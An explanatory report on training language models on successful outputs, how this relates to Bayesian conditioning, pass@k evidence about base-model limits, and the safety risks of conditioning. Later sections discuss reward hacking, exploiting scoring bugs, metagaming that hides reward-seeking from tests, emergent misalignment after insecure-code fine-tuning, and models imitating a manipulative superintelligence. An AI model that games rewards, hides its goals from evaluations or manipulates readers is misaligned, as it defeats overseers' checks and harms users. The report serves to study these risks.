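If developers train a language model only on answers that passed a check, they don't need a label. This method is called rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists it among the effective ways to teach models to reason.

A well-known early version is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the program keeps the reasoning that led to the known answer. The original model is trained on this reasoning, and the improved model tries the problems again. Problems the model never solves would add no training examples, so STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. The hint is itself a form of outcome conditioning. The program then removes the hint from the training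 example. Because the program checks only the final answer, it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

Companies often combine filtering with other training. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. For R1 (2025), DeepSeek filtered answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, trained on them, and then did more reinforcement learning. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, filtering before GRPO raised accuracy on general reasoning from 43.9% to 47.5% but lowered it slightly in math, from 38.4% to 37.1%.

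A filter can also work on single steps. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) describes agents that follow written instructions. A large language model reads records of an agent's behavior and labels the actions that made progress. A small model learns to produce the same labels with less compute, and over several rounds the agent is trained to imitate those of its own actions that the small model labels as productive. This reduces the copying of useless actions from episodes that happened to succeed, but it depends on the large model's labels for what counts as progress.

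Filtering also selects whatever tends to accompany success. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which each answer has a style and a result. Training on correct results then updates the distribution of styles by Bayes' rule. If a model writes half its answers in a formal style and half in a chatty one, and 80% of the formal answers and 40% of the chatty ones are correct, then two thirds of the correct answers are formal. Training on them makes the model more formal, even though nobody rewarded formality.

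### Why choosing one token at a time is short-sighted

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and changes how text is sampled from it. Ordinary next-token sampling uses only the model's probability for each token. To condition on success, the sampler would have to weight that probability by the chance of success after that token. This chance depends on everything that could follow, and a checker can usually judge only finished text.

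Drawing one token at a time works well for someone who wants text like the training data, because it produces each complete text with the probability the model assigns to it. The method is short-sighted when the user wants the most probable text or a successful one. Suppose a first word A has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely endings, while B has a probability of 40% and nearly always leads to the same ending. A program that always takes the most likely next word picks A and finishes with a text whose probability is 6%, although B with its usual ending has a probability of almost 40%.

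Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*. For about 60% of math problems, they found a complete answer that was clearly more probable under the model than the one it produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. On a set of grade-school problems, the gap appeared in 76.5% of wrong answers and 57.3% of correct ones. This correlation doesn't show that short-sighted token choices caused the errors, because hard problems may produce both the gap and the errors.

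They also found that the model's own probabilities reveal mistakes late. The first wrong step in a solution looked about as probable as a correct step, and only after a few more steps did the probabilities clearly fall. Their method, Predictive-Decoding, therefore looks ahead before committing:

1. The model writes several possible continuations, each a few steps long.
2. The program gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its probability.
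3. It draws one continuation according to these weights, keeps only its first step, and repeats.

In one household simulation, the agent has to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. When the model doesn't look ahead, it has the agent pick up a cellphone, which prevents the agent from picking up the clock. Ma and colleagues report gains of 25.3% on such household tasks and 7.2% on the grade-school problems, without extra training or an outside scorer.

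These gains come from conditioning on futures to which the model assigns high probability, which helps only to the extent that probable futures are also good. The program can instead use an outside scorer, which makes the method a form of control as inference. In both cases, the model generates the sampled continuations without lookahead, although it will take the real later steps with lookahead. The method can therefore undervalue plans that need several careful steps in a row, as the runner in the mountain race undervalued the ridge.

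### Sampling from the conditioned distribution

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, estimates the missing factor directly. A second network, the twist function, learns to predict how well an unfinished text is likely to turn out. The program extends many texts in parallel. At intervals it copies those whose predicted outcome has improved and drops those for which it has worsened.

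If one text in 1,000 passes a check, sampling whole texts until one passes takes 1,000 attempts on average. A perfect twist function would make every attempt pass, because it would weight each possible next token by the correct probability that the text will pass. With an imperfect twist function, the method still approaches the exact conditioned distribution as the number of parallel texts grows, but it may need a great many.

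Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, move this work into training. In 2023 Edward Hu and colleagues used their training method to fine-tune a language model so that the probability of each text becomes proportional to a score. One version of the method penalizes the squared difference between the two sides of

log Z + log π(text) = log(π₀(text) × score(text))

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and Z is a learned constant. If the score is the chance of success, the two sides match for every text only when π is the success-conditioned policy.

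Sampling from a conditioned distribution can also help developers find bad behavior. Ordinary sampling would seldom produce the outputs that most need correcting. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a sampler to seek out a model's low-scoring outputs and then trains the model to make those outputs rarer. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs than standard reinforcement learning.

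### Is human-feedback training a form of conditioning?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor of text, now conditioned on something that earns high reward. The alternative is that training produces an agent with a goal. The predictor and the agent could behave identically during training and differently afterwards.

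Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could be false. First, a pre-trained model needs some ability to work out how people pursue their goals in order to predict what they write. Training could connect that ability directly to the model's output and remove the rest of the imagined person. Second, a prompt supplies its condition from outside, but RLHF must build the condition into the network, and a complicated condition might take more capacity to store than a simple goal combined with an ability to work out what earns reward. They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if training preserves much of the original model, which developers can encourage by mixing in ordinary pre-training or adding a KL penalty.

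Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward doesn't determine what the model is conditioned on. Training a model to be helpful could condition it on the text being written by a very helpful AI or by an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would score well.

The strongest theoretical support is the proof that the best policy under a KL penalty is a Bayesian posterior, but real training departs from this result. Hubinger and colleagues point to mode collapse, in which a trained model settles on one kind of high-scoring answer and neglects others that are just as good. Some developers have also dropped the penalty. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* notes that DAPO, an algorithm for training reasoning models, omits it. Luo and colleagues prove that with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, the success-conditioned policy is still among the best solutions. But so is any other policy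 that always passes, including one whose answers don't vary at all.

Much of the evidence since 2023 concerns how training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior in other situations. Anthropic reviews experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. Conditioning explains this well, because insecure code is evidence that its author is careless or malicious, and such an author would also behave badly elsewhere. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it isn't evidence of bad character, so conditioning predicts that the effect should disappear, and experiments confirmed that it does.

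Studies of the networks' internal activity also support this hypothesis. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this broader misbehavior and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in its pre-training data. Other researchers found that prompts and fine-tuning shift a model's personality through the same internal representations. But most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on narrow data, so they support the hypothesis for RLHF only indirectly.

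Anthropic considers the strict view, that fine-tuning is nothing but conditioning, somewhat too strong. In one of its tests, a user announces a coin flip that will decide whether the assistant gets a pleasant task or a harmful one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal odds. The trained model clearly doesn't predict coin flips accurately, but this doesn't rule out conditioning. Conditioning on good outcomes can produce the same bias, because lucky coin flips are more common than chance among texts that end well.

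Anthropic also cites features that exist only after post-training. They made up less than 1% of the features in one study and often relate to refusals or to questions about the model itself. Post-training did teach the model something new, but nobody has a good measure of how much it matters.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning updates the whole network, the rate of a trained persona's behavior on familiar prompts often predicts its rate on unfamiliar ones. For an unsafe persona, updating only early layers spread the behavior more than updating only later ones. Conditioning alone can't explain this difference, because where a network stores evidence doesn't affect the result of Bayes' rule.

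*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that how far a trained behavior spreads depends on how the persona evoked in training relates to the model's default persona. It cites a case reported by OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model. An ideal predictor would probably have confined the quirk to that persona.

The evidence from long reinforcement learning runs is harder to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of a model from the same training run. Metagaming, in which a model reasons about what a test is really measuring, increased, but direct signs of reward-seeking did not rise consistently. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that reward-seeking did increase and metagaming hid it from the tests. If so, the model was moving toward the kind of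 agent that would make the hypothesis false. But the model could also be a predictor portraying a character who wants a high grade, and its written reasoning might look the same in both cases.

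## Do language models trained on success go beyond their base model?

If training on success works like conditioning, a trained model should mostly do more reliably what its base model already did occasionally. Researchers have tested this on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. Most of the trained models come from reinforcement learning, often with GRPO. Here "base model" means the model that reinforcement learning started from, which in some studies had already learned to follow instructions.

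### The pass-at-k test

Accuracy on a single attempt can't show whether training taught a model anything new, because it also rises when the model more often produces solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compare models by pass@k. They draw *k* answers to each problem and count it as solved if at least one passes the check. The chance of solving a problem this way is the same as for best-of-*n* sampling with a perfect checker. A base model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at pass@256.

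Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of 2%, and after 1,024 failures the rate could still be almost 0.3%. Yue and colleagues also point out that with an astronomically large *k*, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. The test therefore measures which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. It doesn't measure how useful the model is, since someone without a checker can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

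Lucky guesses also count as successes. The answers in AIME, an American math competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would "solve" 23% of the problems at pass@256 and 64% at pass@1,024. Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check for lucky guesses. Of the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with correct reasoning. Of the hardest AIME problems, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. Luck is less of a concern with code, because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by chance.

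The sampling settings also affect the results. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 95%. A solution that needs a discarded token can never appear in such a test, however large *k* is, even though the model gives it some probability.

### Evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The versions trained on success did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem (pass@128). On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The same pattern appeared on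 coding problems, where lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success.

A single round of perfect conditioning would let the model solve, on its first attempt, every problem the base model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues found that, with all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tested, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, the training fell well short of perfect conditioning.

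*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions each model solved, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question for most models. The questions covered math, code, science, logic puzzles and facts.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only base model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
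| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, though the difference for Phi-4 is small enough to be chance.

The ProRL model matters most here because its developers offered it as evidence that training can take a model beyond its base. ProRL (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty, which let the model move further from its base. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported lasting gains on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. Four of the ProRL researchers later worked with Wu on the comparison above.

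Their joint results support part of each view. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt and its base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still solved more at the largest number of attempts tested. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%. This result is weak evidence about reasoning, because random guesses would solve nearly every AIME problem in that many attempts, and a model with more varied answers makes more lucky guesses.

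*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of solutions to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In the paper, the model tried each training problem eight times per round. If it succeeds even once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed within 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

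They also found that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but made a larger number of previously solvable problems unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model gains new abilities. Some of the apparent gains may be due to chance, though, because a model with a constant success rate of 0.3% fails all 256 attempts almost half the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that a training method designed to protect rare solutions did better mostly because the trained model could still solve problems that the base model could solve.

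### Can a sharpened base model match a trained one?

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to get the same results without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws each complete text with probability proportional to

*p*(text)^α

where *p* is the base model's probability and α is 4. A text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is the KL-regularized solution from earlier with log *p*(text) as the reward and β = 1/3. The method uses no checker, so it helps only if the model's more probable answers are also more often right.

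Lowering the sampling temperature also favors probable text, but it adjusts each token's probability separately, without accounting for how probable the endings are. In the earlier example, word A had a probability of 60% and ten equally likely endings, while word B had a probability of 40% and nearly always the same ending. At α = 4, power sampling picks B more than 99% of the time, while sampling one token at a time at the equivalent temperature picks it only 16% of the time.

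There are too many possible texts to list, so Karan and Du approximate the target by revising a text repeatedly. The program picks a random position in the text written so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are. This method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

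| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 40.0% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 47.8% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 50.8% |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on both Qwen models. It also beat GRPO on a programming test with all three models, although the GRPO models had been trained only on math. The Phi comparison shows little, because that GRPO run barely improved Phi's math and made its programming worse. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times as fast and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests.

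*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported much less favorable results. With newer models, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 71.1% with standard sampling, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token.

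Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines, because Zhang and colleagues' standard sampling already used a low temperature. Compared with low-temperature sampling, power sampling added 3 to 8 points in Karan and Du's tests and 2 to 4 in Zhang and colleagues'. The sampler's approximation may also fail on long answers, since power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against this sampler than against sharpening in general.

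Zhang and colleagues then examined what the trained model adds. They generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices at 4% of positions | 18.4% |
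| Trained model | 19.3% |

Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's habit of pausing to check, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model's advantage seems to come from making a few choices well, where it picks options that the base model doesn't rank first. In a separate run with 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

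### Problems that the base model never solves

If every answer to a question fails, GRPO has no success to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using factory puzzles based on an old computer game. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen a solution before.

Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For roughly 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set. The same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles.

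Zero successes in 12,800 attempts means the original success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%, so training made success thousands of times as likely. This is much stronger evidence than one or two problems switching between solved and unsolved at pass@256.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of simple replacements, such as turning "dff" into "b". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit, so the model needed valid shortcuts that combine several replacements, and its earlier training data contained none. On the two hardest levels, the model solved none of 32 problems before reinforcement learning,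 with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

They also tried repeated rejection fine-tuning, the simplest form of reconditioning. The model improved faster at first, then stalled. It copied whole answers, including invalid steps that happened to appear in successful ones, whereas GRPO also learned from failures and made those steps rarer. In theory, Bayes' rule also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failures, so the difference probably comes from how well the two methods learn from limited samples. In another test, Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

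The result is weaker for agents that can look things up. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that need two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five of 100 questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. On math problems, which the training didn't include, the agent gained three and lost three. It differed more clearly from an agent trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions, solving nine questions that the imitation agent missed and missing only one that the imitation agent solved.

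A stronger teacher can also supply the missing successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. When they showed the model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability before reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every *k*. These gains show that training can take a model beyond its base model's limit, but the new information came from outside the model.

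### Combining skills the model already has

Models may gain new abilities by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including ones longer than those in training. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model knew. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In their summary of the work, they add that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them, and that earlier pessimistic results hold only where the base model already does well.

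*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. In its arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended two-part solutions to longer chains, but achieved nothing if the earlier training had included no two-part examples. The two results conflict, possibly because the tasks differ.

Training on separate skills has given mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on individual math skills that often failed to carry over to problems combining those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps less with combined tasks. But Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, and it then solved 60% to 70% of some problems with two. They suggest that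 code is easier to combine because a program can include both parts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player builds a target number from given ones, learned to solve larger problems and use unfamiliar forms of arithmetic expression.

Accuracy on problems that call for a qualitatively new approach stayed near zero after reinforcement learning, both in *OMEGA* and in the simulations by Sun and colleagues.

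### Three different limits

The claim that a trained model can't go beyond its base model can mean that it can't produce outputs to which the base model assigns zero probability, that it can't produce outputs that are improbable under the base model, or that it can't outperform the best human in its data.

The base model's support is the set of texts to which it gives nonzero probability. Conditioning can't produce a text outside that set. But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, so its support includes every finite text. The limit therefore rules out almost nothing.

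In practice, what the base model is likely to produce matters much more, because training usually has to find a success before it can reinforce one. Pass@k measures this limit, and training can move it in stages. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time. The whole proof then succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, which is too rare for training to find. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 61% of the time. Partial credit and practice at combining skills can help in the same way.

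Human ability does not set either kind of limit. Even without training on success, a predictor could in principle combine ideas that no single person had combined. Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and beat human experts.

### The mathematical proofs of late 2026

Language models have now passed the human level in parts of mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so there was no human proof to imitate. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the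 work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

Systems like these differ from a base model conditioned once on success. Developers train the underlying models over many rounds, so the 1/*p* caps from each round multiply. A team of agents can also try many approaches, keep the partial results that pass a check, and build on them. Each new check further conditions work that has already passed earlier ones.

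In theory, conditioning exactly on "this proof is correct" would produce a proof in one step, because the base model gives some correct proof a tiny probability. Sampling until a correct proof appears could take more attempts than anyone could ever make. We can't infer that probability from the proofs, and the pass@k studies above don't provide an estimate because the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters.

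## Does conditioning on success bring the dangers of an optimizer?

An optimizer is dangerous mainly because it will take any route to a high score, including routes its designers never thought to forbid. Conditioning also favors whatever leads to success, but it starts from what people ordinarily do. The protection this gives depends mostly on how common honest successes are compared with harmful ones.

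### What a predictor inherits from people

Searching for the image that a program scores as most catlike produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. Asking an image generator for a picture that people would caption "cat" produces a normal cat, because the generator stays close to pictures that exist. Advocates of conditioning hope that asking for a successful plan will likewise produce a normal plan.

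People cleaning a kitchen avoid breaking vases even if their instructions never mention them. A predictor trained on records of their work will rarely break one either, whatever the score rewards. It should also rarely deceive people or resist shutdown, if the people in the records seldom did either. And since it learns from existing records, it does no damage by experimenting.

This argument only works for tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if badly. That seems plausible for cooking or writing economics papers, but less so for running an automated power grid. The predictor also copies the people who succeeded, who may be less scrupulous than average. If 2% of salespeople lie to customers, and liars are five times as likely as the average salesperson to become top sellers, then conditioning on top sales raises the share of liars among the people it copies from 2% to 10%.

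*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues more generally that conditioning is safer because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are rather than how good they are. In its example, a model asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone buying them from a store. An optimizer might instead turn everything it could reach into paperclips.

But the store is the most likely source only when the number of paperclips is modest. By Bayes' rule, a rare outcome is strong evidence for any process that produces it reliably, even if that process is unusual. Suppose ordinary effort reaches a goal once in a billion attempts, and one attempt in a million comes from a far more capable process that succeeds a tenth of the time. The capable process then accounts for about 99% of successes, and a model conditioned on success will imitate that process as well as it can. The process might be a brilliant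 and honest team or an optimizer.

### How safe is one in a million?

If 1% of attempts at a task succeed, and one attempt in a million succeeds by a harmful route, such as bribing an inspector, then conditioning on success raises the probability of the harmful route to one in 10,000. The table shows how this probability changes if honest success is rarer while the harmful route stays at one in a million attempts.

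| Attempts that succeed | Successes that use the harmful route |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | All of them |

Conditioning is therefore safest for tasks that people often complete honestly, and these are also the tasks where it helps least. Even the rate in the first row could be unacceptable in a popular product, because a system used ten million times a day would take the harmful route about a thousand times a day.

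Repeated rounds can make this much worse. If developers keep the top tenth of attempts in each round, and the harmful route always scores in that tenth, its share grows tenfold per round. A route that starts as one in a million attempts would make up all of them after six rounds.

One proposed safeguard is to keep some of the original human records in the training data permanently. If half of the data always comes from people, the harmful route grows about fivefold per round and takes over in nine rounds instead of six. This gives people more time to correct the behavior, but only if they notice it while it is still rare.

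Real models also estimate rare events badly, because training hardly penalizes such errors. If a network gives the harmful route a probability of ten in a million instead of one in a million, its average prediction loss rises by less than 0.00001. But after conditioning on a 1% success rate, the harmful route would appear about once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000. A network may also do something new in a situation unlike its training data. Developers may even welcome this, since new behavior helps repeated training find better methods.

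### How hard should a request push?

The risk depends on how a user asks for success. Suppose ordinary answers score between 0 and 10, and one answer in a million exploits a bug and scores 100.

| Request | How often the model exploits the bug |
|---|---|
| A score of at least 8, which 10% of answers reach | 1 in 100,000 |
| A score in the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Answers weighted by exp(score/10) | 0.8% to 2.2% |
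| Answers weighted by exp(score/5) | At least 98.5% |

Unlike the first two requests, exponential weighting favors a score of 100 over a score of 10, so a modest change in the temperature can turn a rare exploit into the usual answer. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty carries the same risk because its optimum is the exponentially weighted policy.

Over many rounds, the fixed target is the most cautious choice because it doesn't rise as the model improves, but it also doesn't push the model to improve further once the model reaches the target.

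Jeremy Gillen's essay *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes choosing the percentile based on how reliable the score is. Developers first use held-out examples to find an upper limit on the score's average error for ordinary behavior. If the new policy takes no action more than 1/*q* times as often as people do, its average error can be at most 1/*q* times as large. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.005 could grow to 0.05 for the top 10% and to 0.5 for the top 1%.

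Gillen then considers every possible true scoring function that fits within this limit, and looks for the policy whose worst case is best:

*p* = argmax_*p* min_(*V* ∈ *G*(*p*)) E_*p*[*V*]

Here *p* is the policy, *V* is a possible true scoring function, and *G*(*p*) is the set of functions that the error limit allows for that policy. The best policy is often a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of human behavior. In some of Gillen's examples, the best policy also avoids the highest scores because the estimates there are too noisy. A more accurate score automatically allows stronger optimization.

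Gillen notes that conditioned language models already act much like these soft optimizers, but nothing guarantees that their users will choose a safe percentile. A reader replied that people will always want to optimize a little more, and may not notice they have gone too far until it is too late. Gillen agrees this is a problem, but hopes people will be less tempted to change a limit derived from data than an arbitrary one.

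A soft optimizer could also build a successor that maximizes. Gillen tentatively suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected, which requires a way to measure power. Another reader mentions unpublished work suggesting that some quantilizers would avoid building such successors.

### What if the score is wrong?

Most tasks have no perfect test of success, so developers condition on a score that measures success imperfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats this score as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and examines how average quality changes as the required score rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

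The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial gains and losses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of quality, and their tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of quality, then

E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞

where *V* is quality, *X* is the error and *t* is the required score. In other words, the answers with extreme scores are no better on average than answers chosen without looking at the score. If the errors have a very light tail, like a bell curve's, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality instead grows without limit.

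To see the size of the effect, suppose quality and the light-tailed errors each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed errors exceed any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³.

| Answers selected by score | Average quality, light-tailed errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
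| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a huge score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality. Testing only the top 10% wouldn't reveal this problem. Neither would measuring the typical size of the errors, because the heavy-tailed errors have the smaller standard deviation, 0.87.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original policy stays arbitrarily small. In the example above, an error greater than one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces such an error once in 1,000 answers gains at least 1,000 points on average, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.03. That policy makes those answers 10¹⁵ times as common, whereas conditioning on the top 1% can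 make an answer at most 100 times as common. Moderate conditioning is therefore safer here than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reward models have heavy tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a small Llama chat model looked like a bell curve. A second reward model gave similar results on 30,000 strings of random tokens, but the first model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only small gains, from strings that the chat model would almost never write. These results suggest that the two models tested have light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

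Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that requiring a higher score will keep raising quality if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those between −1 and 1 in quality. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range, so the average quality doesn't rise much above 1, however high the required score. This happens even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

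Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that a language model's true performance eventually falls when it is trained hard against an imperfect reward model. Capping the reward can prevent extreme errors from dominating, but may cause other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit a loss once it passed the cap.

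### When a good answer points to an AI author

Text that is too good for a person to have written suggests that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the players were most likely exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. A model asked to continue a game that strong would imitate a chess program.

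Imitating a chess program is harmless. But if a user asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, the most likely author might be a malign superintelligence trying to manipulate its readers. Even a predictor that isn't superintelligent could produce something dangerous by guessing what such a system would write. A good predictor also gives some probability to things absent from its training data, so this could happen even if that data contains no examples of malign superintelligence.

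Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of *m* to a malign superintelligence already existing. In the worst case, this system would fake whatever the user asks to see. If the requested text has a probability of *c*, the malign system produces it in *m*/*c* of the cases where it appears. If *m* is one in a million, that share is 0.1% for text with a probability of one in a thousand and 100% for text with a probability of one in a million. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat *m* as a lower limit on the probability of a safe request.

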